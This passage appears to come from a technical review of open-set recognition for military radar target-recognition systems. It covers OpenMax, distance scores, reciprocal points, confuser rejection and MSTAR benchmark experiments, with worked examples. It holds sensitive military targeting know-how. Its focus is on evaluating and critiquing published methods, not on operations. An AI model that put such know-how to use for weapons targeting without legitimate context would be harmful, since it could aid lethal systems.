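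The Mahalanobis distance can be useful even if the assumption is wrong, but reported results often include other steps. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, used photographs of house numbers as unlisted objects, and set thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of listed images. The softmax score rejected 32 per cent of the house numbers and the Mahalanobis distance rejected 55 per cent. Two additions raised the second figure to 96 per cent, a larger gain than the change of score gave. One adjusts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the score and then scores the image again, which widened the gap in scores between listed and unlisted images. The other combines distances from several layers of the network, with weights learned from validation images.

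The kind of unlisted object matters at least as much. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, also on CIFAR-10, a system using the Mahalanobis distance accepted 9 per cent of house numbers but 84 per cent of photographs of places. A newer variant by Müller and Hein, which *MahaVar* (2026) describes and extends, first scales each image's feature vector to a length of 1 so that the features better fit the assumed Gaussian distributions.

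### The nearest-neighbour rule

Sun and colleagues avoid any assumption about the shape of the clouds. Their method stores the features of every training image, scaled to length 1, and finds the distance from a new image to its kth nearest neighbour among them:

z = f / ‖f‖

r_k = distance from z to the kth nearest training image

The system accepts the image if r_k is no larger than a threshold. With k = 1, a single odd training image can make the system accept anything near it. A larger k requires several training images nearby, but it can make the system reject an unusual view of a real target that has few neighbours. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. On MSTAR, 50 neighbours would be more than a fifth of the BTR-70 training images, taken from a wide range of directions.

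Scaling the features to length 1 removes their overall strength and keeps only their proportions. The truck whose features are twice as strong as a T-72's no longer gains from that strength. But scaling also places a faint image with the right proportions among the T-72s, when its low outputs might otherwise have led the classifier to reject it.

On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour rule accepted an average of 29 per cent of unlisted images, compared with 38 per cent for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. The Mahalanobis distance was better on house numbers, however, where the nearest-neighbour rule accepted 28 per cent.

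Distance scores should catch confusers whose mix of features is unlike that of any listed vehicle, including some that produce a large output. They should miss near-copies of a target. They also miss confusers that look different to a person but have similar features in the network, as happened with the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### Setting the threshold from training images

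All of these scores need a threshold, and a developer can choose one without any confusers. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, give a recipe for the nearest-neighbour rule on SAR images:

1. Choose an acceptable false-rejection rate, such as 1 per cent.
2. For every training image, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbour among the other training images.
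3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
4. Use the distance 99 per cent of the way up the list as the threshold.

A three-vehicle classifier trained on 233 BMP-2 images, 233 BTR-70 images and 232 T-72 images has 698 distances, one for each training image. For a false-rejection rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the 691st smallest distance. For 5 per cent, it is the 663rd smallest, and 35 training images lie beyond it.

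Rainey and colleagues tested the recipe on 10,000 new images that, like the training images, showed simulated vehicles with added noise. They used four networks and set k to 1, 10 and 100. At a nominal rejection rate of 1 per cent, the systems rejected between 1.0 and 1.7 per cent of the new images. Rates slightly above 1 per cent are unsurprising because a network usually fits its training images more closely than new ones. Setting the threshold on separate validation images of the listed targets would reduce this error.

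In MSTAR, the nearest neighbour of a training image is often an almost identical view of the same vehicle. The distances in step 2 may therefore be much smaller than those for another T-72 with different equipment, and the system would then reject that tank too often.

The recipe controls only the false-rejection rate, not Pfa. The same is true of the softmax, raw-output, energy and Mahalanobis scores when developers set their thresholds this way.

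### OpenMax

OpenMax, from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, adds an "unknown" class to a trained network without retraining it. It measures the distance between whole patterns of outputs. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark normally produces fairly high outputs for other sharks and low ones for birds. An object outside the trained classes may produce a high hammerhead output without the rest of that pattern.

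The method has five steps, the first two of which take place before the system is in use:

1. For each listed type, average the outputs of all training images that the network classified correctly. The result is the type's mean activation vector.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to the mean, keep the largest distances (20 in the original work), and fit a Weibull distribution to them. Statisticians use this distribution for extreme values.
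3. For a new image, measure the distance d to the mean of each of the highest-scoring types, and convert it into a probability that the image is an outlier: W(d) = 1 − exp[−((d − τ)/λ)^κ]. The fit supplies the values of τ, λ and κ, and W is zero for distances below τ.
4. Take part of each of those outputs away and add it to a new "unknown" output. The part removed is the output times W times a rank factor, which is 1 for the highest output and falls in equal steps for the others.
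5. Apply softmax to the reduced outputs and the unknown output together. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The weight formula printed in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* contains only the exponential part of W. If used as printed, it would reduce the outputs of typical images more than those of outliers. The paper's text describes the full expression, as in step 3.

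Suppose T-72 training images have average outputs of 12, 1 and 0. The distance from that mean to the image with outputs of 6, 2 and 1 is √(6² + 1² + 1²), or 6.2. If few real T-72s are that far from the mean, W might be 0.9 for the T-72. Suppose W is 1 for the other two vehicles, whose means are further away. The rank factors are 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

| | T-72 | BMP-2 | BTR-70 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
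| Original output | 6 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Amount removed | 5.40 | 1.33 | 0.33 | none |
| New output | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 7.07 |
| New probability | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.5% |

The system rejects an image to which softmax alone assigned a 97.6 per cent probability of being a T-72. If T-72 training images had average outputs of 7, 2 and 1, the image's distance from that average would be 1 and W could be zero. The T-72 would then keep its output of 6, the unknown output would be 1.67, and the system would accept the image as a T-72 with a probability of 97.8 per cent. The system switches from accepting the image to rejecting it when W for the T-72 reaches about 0.36.

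*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* tested OpenMax on 50,000 ImageNet photographs of listed types, 15,000 of unlisted types and 15,000 "fooling" images, which other researchers had generated to produce high outputs while looking like nothing recognizable. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax threshold did, about 4.3 per cent of the total. Because half the images to be rejected were fooling images, the gain on ordinary unlisted objects may have been smaller.

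The developers used a sample of unlisted images to tune the number of extreme distances, the number of outputs to adjust and the final threshold. OpenMax can run without such a sample, but then someone has to guess these settings. Increasing the number of extreme distances made the system reject more unlisted images but also more images from the listed classes.

OpenMax should reject an object that produces one high output but an otherwise unusual pattern of outputs. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* acknowledges that OpenMax will probably not reject unlisted types that closely resemble listed ones, such as another species of shark. A T-62 poses the same problem for a system that lists the T-72. OpenMax also represents each type by a single mean, which may be a weakness on radar, where a vehicle's appearance changes greatly with azimuth. The paper argues that one mean is enough if the network's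 outputs depend little on the direction of view, but this may not be true of a network trained on a few hundred radar images.

### Changes to OpenMax for radar images

Giusti, Ghio and colleagues found two errors that can occur however well the Weibull distribution fits (*Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images*, 2022). Both arise because the unknown output is the sum of the removed amounts. If a network tends to produce positive outputs for many types, the sum can make the unknown output the largest even when the image lies close to the mean of a listed target. If it produces large negative outputs, they can lower the sum enough that the system accepts a confuser. *Open set recognition in SAR images using the Openmax approach* (2022) reports the same two errors.

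Giusti and colleagues worked through two images with a network trained on eight vehicle types. The first image was close to the BTR-70 mean, at a distance of 5.5, so OpenMax left its BTR-70 output of 22.4 unchanged. The unknown output was still 14.2, mostly because the image also had an output of 13.9 for the M2 infantry fighting vehicle. The system accepted the image, but would have rejected it if the outputs for other vehicles had been somewhat higher. The second image had its highest output, 21.0, for the M2, but was 20.3 from the M2 mean. OpenMax removed nearly all of that output, the unknown output rose to 39.9, and the system rejected the image.

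A high output for a second vehicle type can be normal. For images of the M548, a tracked cargo carrier, the average output was 29.3 for the M548 and 18.1 for the M35 truck. For a typical M548, OpenMax would move about 15.8 of the M35 output to "unknown", even though that output is normal for an M548.

The method of Giusti and colleagues compares an image's similarity to each listed type with the similarities between the types themselves. It also shifts the outputs so that none is negative, applies an extra function to them when the system is in use but not during training, and uses all the training distances instead of only the largest. With these changes, a developer no longer has to choose how many extreme distances to fit or how many outputs to adjust. *Extended Openmax approach for the classification of radar images* (Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) also aimed to work without prior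 knowledge of the unlisted vehicles.

These changes correct the calculation of the unknown output but cannot separate a confuser from a listed target that produces the same outputs.

### Training that leaves room for unlisted objects

The methods above work on an already trained network. Other methods change the training so that images of the same type of target form tighter clusters, which leaves more empty space where images of unlisted objects can fall.

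Supervised contrastive training moves the features of images from the same class together and those of different classes apart. When Sun and colleagues used it with their nearest-neighbour rule on CIFAR-10, the average share of unlisted images accepted fell from 29 to 11 per cent. The benefit depended on how similar the unlisted images were to the training images. The system accepted 2 per cent of house numbers but 39 per cent of images from CIFAR-100, a related collection of small photographs with other classes. For SAR, *Exploring Reinforced Class Separability and Discriminative Representations* (2024) combines training for greater separation with a different threshold for each vehicle type, because images of some types vary more than others.

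Prototype methods learn one or more reference points for each listed type along with the features. If the prototype for type k is m_k, a typical rule is:

p(type k) is proportional to exp(−‖f − m_k‖²)

Training moves each image's features towards the prototype for its vehicle type. In use, the system assigns an image to the type with the nearest prototype, or rejects it if that prototype is too far away. This resembles classifying by distance to class means, except that the network learns features that suit the distance rule.

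Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, argue that prototypes can drift into the region where unlisted objects fall, because nothing in the training represents those objects. They use reciprocal points, which turn the idea round. The reciprocal point of the T-72 stands for everything that is not a T-72, and training pushes T-72 images away from it. For m features and a reciprocal point P_k, the measure of separation is:

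d_k = ‖f − P_k‖² / m − f · P_k

The first term is the squared distance, averaged over the features. The second is the dot product, which is negative when the features point in the opposite direction to P_k, so subtracting it increases d_k. The probability of type k is proportional to exp(γd_k), where γ is a positive constant, so a *larger* separation from the T-72's reciprocal point makes the T-72 more probable. Training penalises the network if the first term exceeds a learned limit R, which stops it from pushing the targets outwards indefinitely. In use, the system picks the type with the largest d_k and rejects the image if that value is below R.

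Suppose there are two features, the T-72's reciprocal point is at (−1, 0), and R is 5. A T-72 image at (2, 0) has a first term of 9/2 = 4.5, which is within the limit. Its dot product is −2, so d is 6.5 and the system accepts it. An unlisted vehicle with weak features at (0, 0.5) has a d of 0.625, and the system rejects it.

However, an object at (20, 0) has a d of 240.5, so the system accepts it as a T-72 even though it is far from every T-72 training image. The penalty limits where training images can fall but has no effect on a new image. With a prototype at (2, 0), the system would reject the object because it is 18 units away. Reciprocal points should therefore catch confusers with weak or mixed features, while prototypes should also catch those with unusually strong features. Neither is likely to catch a confuser whose features match those of a listed vehicle.

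Xiao and colleagues also adapted the features to radar by setting the initial filters in the network's first layer to the expected responses of simple reflectors of various lengths and orientations. In a closed-set test, this raised accuracy by 9.4 percentage points with a training sample size of 20 and by 0.7 points with a size of 80. Such filters could help the classifier reject a confuser whose reflecting edges are arranged differently from a target's, a difference that an ordinary network with few training images might not learn to measure.

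### Adding rejection to a detector

The methods so far work on a chip that an earlier stage has cut out of the scene. A detector such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once") instead processes a larger image in a single pass, drawing a box around each possible object and computing an output for each listed type. A developer can add rejection without retraining the detector. For each box that passes the detector's usual confidence threshold, the software computes one of the scores above from the box's outputs or features and changes the label to "unknown" if the score is too low. The developer sets the score threshold using scenes with labelled targets, for example at the value that keeps 95 per cent of the correctly named boxes.

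Many versions of YOLO classify objects by converting each output separately with a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), instead of using softmax. Outputs of 6, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 99.8, 88.1 and 73.1 per cent, which do not have to add up to 100. If all three outputs are ten lower, the highest probability is 1.8 per cent, so the detector can reject an object that matches every listed type poorly without needing an additional score.

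Designers can also add separate yes-or-no decisions to a classifier. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) built a plug-in module, the category-aware binary classifier, to help target recognition software handle unlisted classes. They report that it outperformed many open-set methods on CIFAR-10 and on DSIAC, a military image collection. But a yes-or-no decision depends on its negative examples, so a T-72 decision trained against only BMP-2s and BTR-70s may still accept a bulldozer.

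A detector also learns from negative examples outside the labelled boxes, because training usually treats everything there as background. If the training scenes contain unlabelled trucks, the detector learns to ignore similar trucks, which makes them in-library confusers even if nobody intended this. To test the detector on unfamiliar vehicles, researchers therefore need to check the backgrounds of the training scenes as well as the list of labels.

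A rejection step added to a detector should catch objects that the detector boxed because they resemble vehicles but whose features differ from those of every listed type. It will probably miss near-copies of a listed type, for the same reasons a classifier does. Because it works only on the boxes it receives, it can remove false alarms but cannot recover a real target that the detector has discarded as background.

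## Experiments that hold out MSTAR vehicles as unknowns

The easiest way to test rejection on MSTAR is to train a classifier on some of the vehicle types and test it on all of them, which requires no new images. There are 120 ways to hold out three of the ten benchmark types and 210 ways to hold out four, but researchers keep using the same few.

### The three-target test of 1998

In a standard experiment that AFRL published in 1998, the listed targets were the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72, and the confusers were the D7 bulldozer and 2S1 howitzer. The counts from Wise and colleagues add up to 1,365 images of the listed targets and 548 of the confusers at 15 degrees, the usual test angle. The target images show three BMP-2s, one BTR-70 and three T-72s. Developers usually train on one vehicle of each type, so the test also includes BMP-2s and T-72s that the system has not seen.

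The 548 confuser images are of two vehicles, a bulldozer and a howitzer. A system with a Pfa of 10 per cent would accept about 55 of them. The pooled Pfa would be the same whether all 55 showed the howitzer, which has tracks and a gun turret like a tank, or half showed the bulldozer.

Five years later, AFRL reversed the howitzer's role. In AdaptSAPS, its 2003 test package, the 2S1 is a target, so accepting it is a correct detection. A developer trains a system on 72 images of a single T-72 and 72 clutter chips, then runs it through ten "missions" of 120 chips each. After every chip, the software gives the system the true label, target or non-target, so that the system can adapt. In the two missions with the most confusers, 36 of the 120 chips show the bulldozer, the truck or the SLICY test object. The bulldozer is an out-of-library confuser only the first time it appears, because the system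 can learn from that chip before processing the next one.

### Correlation filters and longer target lists

David Casasent and his co-workers extended the three-target test between 2004 and 2007. In *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data* (2004), Ramamoorthy and Casasent increased the number of targets to eight and kept two vehicles as confusers. They also tried two new confusers alongside the two standard ones.

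Ramamoorthy and Casasent took their features from the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into wave patterns. They used only the strength of each pattern, which stays the same when the vehicle sits slightly off-centre in the chip. Their classifier represents each vehicle as a curve through the feature space, which shows how the features change with azimuth, the direction of view. It compares a new image with the nearest curve. Unlike OpenMax's single average for each type, the curve can follow these changes. When they put all ten types on the list of known vehicles, none was left to hold out, so they tested whether the classifier could reject clutter instead.

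Patnaik and Casasent (2005), in *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data*, also used three targets and two confusers, but classified them with correlation filters. A correlation filter is a template that the software slides across a chip, computing how well the two match at each position. A high peak indicates the target. MINACE stands for "minimum noise and correlation energy", and a MINACE filter should give a sharp peak for its own target and low values elsewhere. Each filter covers only a range of viewing directions, so each vehicle needs several.

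A setting called c controls how much variation in the target a MINACE filter tolerates. More tolerance also makes the filter more likely to match other objects. In 2005, Patnaik and Casasent chose c automatically, using training images of the target and a validation set of confuser and clutter images, so examples of things to reject influenced the finished system. If the validation images showed the same bulldozer and howitzer as the test images, these were in-library confusers, and the test is weak evidence of how the system would handle a vehicle that the developers had never seen.

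In *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, Patnaik and Casasent (2007) used the ten-class data and kept all confuser, clutter and test images out of training and validation. Unlike most earlier work, they did not tell the system which way the vehicle was facing, because estimates of orientation from SAR images have a large margin of error.

A confuser is harder to reject when the system isn't given the vehicle's orientation and when more vehicles are listed. A system given the orientation compares a chip only with the filters for that direction. Without it, the system has to try every filter, and one good match is enough to cause a false alarm. Suppose each listed vehicle has six filters, and each filter wrongly matches a bulldozer 0.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With three listed vehicles there are 18 filters, and the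 chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − 0.995¹⁸, or 8.6 per cent. With ten there are 60 filters, and the chance is 26 per cent. Real filters do not err independently, so the true increase would be smaller, but a Pfa measured with three targets does not carry over to a system with ten.

### Neural-network results

Researchers later repeated these experiments with neural networks. An early test of OpenMax on radar, *open set recognition in synthetic aperture radar*, used the measured images in SAMPLE and focused on how to fit the extreme distances. The table below covers four experiments on MSTAR from 2024 and 2025. The two middle rows both use the prototype method with a separate threshold for each vehicle type. F1 combines precision (the share of images given a class's label that belong to that class) and recall (the share of images in a class that get its label) into one number, averaged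 over the classes.

| Method | Listed | Held out | Score and threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal points, Xiao and colleagues, 2024 | 2S1, BRDM-2, BTR-60, D7, T-62, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4 | BMP-2, BTR-70, T-72 | Separation from the reciprocal point; limit learned in training | Accuracy 89.0%, F1 89.6% |
| Prototypes with a threshold for each type, 2024 | BMP-2, BTR-70, T-72 | The other seven | Distance to the nearest prototype; largest distance among that type's correctly classified training images | Accuracy 94.2%, F1 90.7%, Pfa 5.8% |
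| Prototypes with a threshold for each type, 2024 | Four types chosen at random | The other six | As above | Accuracy 81.6%, F1 81.5% |
| Mixed features as artificial unknowns, 2025 | All except the ZSU-23-4 | ZSU-23-4 | An extra "unknown" output; no separate threshold | Accuracy 90.3% |

The threshold rules in the first three rows use only images of listed targets, so a developer without confusers could apply them. But only one of the four results includes a Pfa. Accuracy here is the share of all test images for which the system correctly names a listed vehicle or rejects an unlisted one, and it depends heavily on the mix of images.

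Xiao and colleagues' test set has 1,838 images of listed vehicles and 587 of held-out ones. A classifier that named every listed vehicle correctly but never rejected an image would score 75.8 per cent. OpenMax scored lower, at 73.7 per cent. When only the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 are listed, the proportions of the same 2,425 images are reversed, and a system that rejects every image would score 75.8 per cent. OpenMax scored 78.2 per cent in that case.

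An accuracy of 89.0 per cent on Xiao and colleagues' test leaves about 267 errors. If all of them were held-out vehicles that the system accepted, the Pfa would be 45 per cent, and if none were, it would be zero. The average recall narrows the range. With a recall of 88.8 per cent, the system made about 207 errors on listed vehicles, which leaves about 60 accepted images of unlisted ones, for a Pfa of roughly 10 per cent. The same arithmetic gives estimates for the other methods that Xiao and colleagues tested:

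| Method | Accuracy | Average recall | Estimated Pfa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 73.7% | 72.7% | 23% |
| Largest raw output | 86.7% | 87.8% | 17% |
| Category-aware binary classifier | 86.8% | 85.8% | 10% |
| Reciprocal points | 89.0% | 88.8% | 10% |

These estimates are rough because they treat average recall as the share of listed images that the system named correctly. Even so, the largest raw output and the category-aware classifier have almost the same accuracy, but the first probably accepts more unlisted vehicles and the second makes more errors on listed ones. Changing either threshold might remove most of this difference.

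In the 2024 test with three listed targets, OpenMax correctly named 75 per cent of listed vehicles with a Pfa of 21 per cent, close to its estimated performance with seven targets. The method with a threshold for each type correctly named 94 per cent with a Pfa of 5.8 per cent. Another method, which fixes the centre of each class in advance, had a lower Pfa of 3.7 per cent but correctly named only 81 per cent. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms might prefer this method, or might get a similar result by tightening the per-type thresholds.

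### Artificial unknowns

The 2025 experiment with the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun shows that better rejection can have drawbacks. It began with an ordinary network trained on the other nine vehicle types. Tested on all ten, the network was 87.5 per cent accurate, although it misclassified every ZSU-23-4 as another vehicle. Adding a tenth output without training examples for it made no difference.

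They then created artificial examples of unknown vehicles by mixing the features of two listed types:

artificial unknown = λ × features of one type + (1 − λ) × features of another

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and if it is 0.5, the result lies halfway between, say, a BRDM-2 and a bulldozer. With these examples in training, the network recognized 45 per cent of the ZSU-23-4 images as unknown. When the designers also tightened the clusters of listed vehicles, the figure rose to 77 per cent, for a Pfa of 23 per cent.

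But overall accuracy was then 87.7 per cent, almost the same as for the network that never rejected anything. The network now handled about 211 of the 274 ZSU-23-4 images taken at 15 degrees correctly, so for overall accuracy to stay almost the same, it must have made more than 200 additional errors on listed vehicles. Having a nine-type network and a ten-type network share what they learn corrected some of these errors and raised accuracy to 90.3 per cent.

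Mixing produces points between the listed types, so the method should help most with a confuser that combines traits of two listed vehicles, and less with one whose features lie outside the whole group. An experiment that holds out only one vehicle cannot show which case is more common.

*Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) also adds artificial classes during training. It gives them soft labels, which divide an example between several classes, and scores new images by their similarity and dissimilarity to known ones. It outperformed other methods on two widely used datasets.

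Tuning also affects comparisons between methods. In another part of the 2025 experiment, the designers compared their method with OpenMax and three others, and searched between 0.1 and 0.9 for the threshold that best separated listed from unlisted vehicles. This search needs images of both, so it gave the older methods a better threshold than a developer could have found without confusers. Those methods might therefore do worse in the field than in the test.

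### Whether listed accuracy and rejection rise together

Xiao and colleagues compared their method with the three others while reducing the number of listed vehicle types from seven to three. Every method performed worse once unlisted vehicles appeared, and theirs was the most stable. They conclude that methods that do well on listed vehicles alone also tend to do well when unlisted ones are present.

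This agrees with what Vaze and colleagues found for photographs, but the evidence is weaker. They measured rejection with AUROC, which doesn't depend on whether the classifier names a listed object correctly. Xiao and colleagues used accuracy and F1, which both do. With seven listed types, about three quarters of the test images show listed vehicles, so a method that names them better gets a higher open-set score even if it is no better at rejecting unknowns.

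For example, the accuracies of OpenMax and the category-aware classifier differ by 13 percentage points. By the estimates above, the category-aware classifier made about 242 fewer errors on listed vehicles and about 74 fewer on unlisted ones, so about three quarters of its advantage came from listed vehicles. Comparing AUROC across many networks, with the same vehicles held out, would be a fairer test of the link on radar images.

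### Infrared images

Safaei and colleagues tested their category-aware classifier on DSIAC, a US military collection of visible and infrared images. Eight of its ten target types are military, including the T-72, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70, and the other two are civilian, a pickup truck and a sport utility vehicle. Holding out the pickup tests whether a system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, while holding out the T-72 tests whether it can tell one armoured vehicle from another. An average over both kinds of held-out type doesn't show how well the system does on either test.

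In Xiao and colleagues' test on MSTAR, the category-aware classifier was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than using the largest raw output, although it outperformed many other methods on DSIAC's infrared images. A ranking of methods on infrared images may therefore not hold for radar. Thermal cameras record heat, from engines and exhaust for example, so a truck that looks like a tank on radar may look quite different in a thermal image.

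### Which vehicles the researchers hold out

The two middle rows of the table of experiments show most clearly how much the choice of known vehicles matters. The prototype method had an F1 of 90.7 per cent when the known vehicles were the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72. With four known types chosen at random, F1 was 81.5 per cent and accuracy was almost 13 points lower. The second test should have been easier, because it was 24 per cent open and the first was 32 per cent open, and scores in the same work generally fell as openness rose. The three-target list therefore seems unusually favourable.

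The ranking of methods can also change from one test to another. Reciprocal points did best of the four methods in Xiao and colleagues' test. An earlier version of the idea, which also generates artificial unknowns, did worse than OpenMax in the 2024 test with three listed targets, classifying 68 per cent of the listed vehicles correctly with a Pfa of 27 per cent. Xiao and colleagues' network differs in other ways, including its radar-specific filters, so the choice of vehicles is only one possible reason for the difference. A developer who read only one of these comparisons would misjudge how reliable the approach is.

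Some experiments also give vehicles odd roles. Xiao and colleagues put the bulldozer and the ZIL-131 truck on the target list and held out the T-72 tank and two other armoured vehicles. This is a legitimate test of rejection, but its Pfa measures how often the system mistakes those three vehicles for listed targets, not how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for armour.

With three listed targets, the seven held-out types are the bulldozer, the truck and five military vehicles. The Pfa of 5.8 per cent amounts to about 106 of the 1,838 images of these seven types at 15 degrees. If all 106 showed the T-62, the Pfa would be 39 per cent for that tank and zero for the other six types. If they were spread evenly, no vehicle would stand out. An operator would react very differently to these two cases, so a separate Pfa for each held-out vehicle would be more useful than the average.

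Even seven held-out types are a small sample of the vehicles a system might encounter, and each type is represented by a single physical vehicle.

### Whether rejection depends on the site

In the three-target test, a system might also reject the confusers because of where the radar recorded them. Wise and colleagues list the number of images of each object by collection and depression angle. At 15 degrees, the objects form two distinct groups:

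| Images of each object at 15 degrees | Objects |
|---|---|
| 191 to 196 | Three BMP-2s, the BTR-60, the BTR-70, three T-72s |
| 271 to 274 | 2S1, BRDM-2, D7, T-62, ZIL-131, ZSU-23-4, SLICY, eight other T-72s |

The 1995 Alabama collection has images only at 15 and 17 degrees. Five objects in the second group, including the 2S1, also have images at about 30 and 45 degrees, which must come from the 1996 Florida collection. No object in the first group has images at these higher angles. The D7 has images only at 15 and 17 degrees, but its image counts, 274 and 299, are the same as the 2S1's. The three listed targets were therefore almost certainly imaged in Alabama, and both confusers in Florida more than a year later.

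The ground at the two sites may differ in vegetation, soil and moisture, all of which affect radar echoes. Ground fills most of each chip. A rejection score that responds to unfamiliar ground would reject the bulldozer and the howitzer without distinguishing either from a tank. It would also reject a T-72 on unfamiliar ground.

Classifiers can use the ground in MSTAR images. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* notes that some methods classified the images well even with the targets hidden, which suggests a bias in the dataset. An analysis of a neural network on two SAR datasets found that the target and the surrounding clutter each affected the network's decisions more than the shadow did.

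AdaptSAPS guarded against part of this problem by telling developers not to use the site, time, latitude or longitude recorded in each image file's header. But it assumed that the collection was not a significant operating condition and did not separate the images by collection, so a system that ignores the header can still pick up the site from the pixels.

This does not prove that published systems rejected confusers by their background. If all three listed targets were imaged in Alabama, the ground does not help a classifier tell them apart, so training does not directly reward learning about it. The classifier's features might still respond to unfamiliar ground, but the Pfa alone cannot show whether they do.

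In Xiao and colleagues' test, the site could even make rejection harder. Six of their seven listed types belong to the Florida group, while the BTR-60 belongs to the Alabama group with all three held-out types. A network could learn to recognize the BTR-60 partly by its Alabama ground, and would then tend to mistake the held-out vehicles for it. Before adding reciprocal points, Xiao and colleagues found that the features of the held-out vehicles overlapped with those of the BTR-60. This is consistent with a site effect but isn't good evidence for one, because the features also overlapped with those of the 2S1, from Florida, and because the BTR-60 is a wheeled personnel carrier much like the held-out BTR-70.

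The public images allow better checks. Researchers could cover the vehicle in each chip and see whether the rejection score still separates targets from confusers. If it does, the system can tell them apart by the ground alone. They could also train a system on the Alabama T-72s and test it on the eight from Florida, which it should accept. Many false rejections would suggest that the system depends on the site, although the Florida tanks also differ in version or equipment. The held-out BTR-60 allows the opposite check, because the system should reject it even though it comes from the same site as the three listed targets.

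### The case for a shared test

Despite these faults, a shared test has advantages. Anyone can obtain the images and repeat an experiment, and researchers can test a new method on the same vehicles used to test older methods. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger SAR vehicle dataset, attributes MSTAR's popularity to its balanced numbers of images and varied imaging conditions, and notes the many algorithms and experimental settings developed around it. By contrast, two ship datasets lack a standard benchmark, so researchers choose their own subsets of the classes, which makes results hard to compare.

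The defence works best for comparisons between methods on the same split. If one method has half the Pfa of another at the same Pd on the same held-out vehicles, the difference is informative, even if neither figure would hold in the field. The defence is less convincing if the site affects the results, because a method that relies more on the ground would gain an unfair advantage.

Published comparisons often fall short of this standard. Researchers choose different vehicles, thresholds and measures, and "openness" has more than one formula. For five listed types out of ten, the formula from Scheirer and colleagues gives 18 per cent, but the 2025 experiment with artificial unknowns reports 29 per cent. Plots of performance against openness therefore cannot be compared directly across papers.

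Researchers could fix most of these problems by running all 120 experiments with three held-out types and reporting the Pfa for each held-out vehicle at a fixed false-rejection rate. MSTAR is small enough to make that many training runs practical. The results would show which pairs of vehicles a method confuses and how much its average depends on the split, though they would still cover only ten types.

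*ATRNet-STAR* offers more variety, with 40 vehicle types and over 190,000 images. It argues that high scores under MSTAR's ideal conditions do not show that recognition is solved, and it compares 15 methods in seven settings. Its stated aim is stable recognition across many types and conditions, which is a different task from rejecting unlisted vehicles. One later experiment with data derived from it tested a network on the ten MSTAR types, with the vehicles off-centre and rotated, and accuracy was only 41 per cent. Every class in that test was listed, so the result does not measure false alarms from unlisted or civilian vehicles. Researchers could hold out 20 of the 40 types at a time and repeat the experiment with different halves, and they would learn far more about how classifiers handle unfamiliar vehicles than they could from any split of MSTAR's ten.

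## Training on some confusers and testing on others

Developers can train a system to reject some objects, such as a bulldozer or a few kinds of truck, by using images of them as in-library confusers. Testing the system on out-of-library confusers, which were not in its training data, then shows whether it has learned to reject anything else.

### Confuser models in 2005

Zelnio, Ross and Bryant (2005) tried this on MSTAR with a simple matching system in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*. Such a system stores models of the targets and computes the mean squared error (the average squared difference) between a new image and each model. It declares a target if the smallest error is low enough. Zelnio and colleagues also stored models of confusers, so that the decision could depend on how well the image matched those too.

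Suppose the system accepts any image with an error below 10 against a target model. It would then accept a truck with an error of 8 against the T-72. If the library also contains a bulldozer model, and the truck's error against it is only 5, the system can reject the truck as a closer match to the bulldozer, without having been trained on trucks. The bulldozer model does not help with a T-62 tank that has an error of 4 against the T-72 and 9 against the bulldozer, because the system would still accept it as a T-72.

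Zelnio and colleagues also modelled how match scores are distributed for targets and for confusers, which lets the system convert a score into the probability that the image shows a target. If targets and confusers are equally frequent, and a given score is three times as common among confusers as among targets, that probability is 25 per cent.

Confuser models raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.94. For out-of-library confusers, the two additions together had these effects:

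| Fixed quantity | Without the additions | With both additions |
|---|---|---|
| Pfa = 0.1 | Pd = 0.40 | Pd = 0.65 |
| Pd = 0.9 | Pfa = 0.50 | Pfa = 0.35 |

The error in the system's estimate of its own confidence (root mean square) also fell, from 0.27 to 0.09.

This is a real improvement on unfamiliar confusers, but an operator who wants to find 90% of targets would still get false alarms from 35% of these confusers. The published AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.94 make performance look better, probably because they come from a test that included easier confusers. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives AUROCs of only about 0.76 and 0.84 for out-of-library confusers.

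### Losses that teach a network to reject

With a neural network, the obvious way to use confusers is to add a "background" output for everything that is not a target. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, object that this requires the network to put all unlisted objects in one region of the feature space, however different they are. They keep only the outputs for listed types and change the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes. Their entropic open-set loss has two cases:

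J_E = −ln p(c), for an image of listed type c

J_E = −(1/C) × [ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(C)], for a confuser

C is the number of listed types and p is the softmax probability. The first case is the usual loss for training a classifier. The second case, used for confusers, is lowest when all the probabilities are equal, so it trains the network not to favor any listed type.

The earlier outputs of 6 for the T-72, 2 for the BMP-2 and 1 for the BTR-70 give the T-72 a probability of 97.6 per cent. If the image shows a T-72, the loss is 0.02. If it shows a bulldozer, the loss is (0.02 + 4.02 + 5.02)/3, or 3.02. Training therefore pushes the three outputs for the bulldozer closer together, since the loss reaches its minimum of ln 3, or 1.10, when they are equal.

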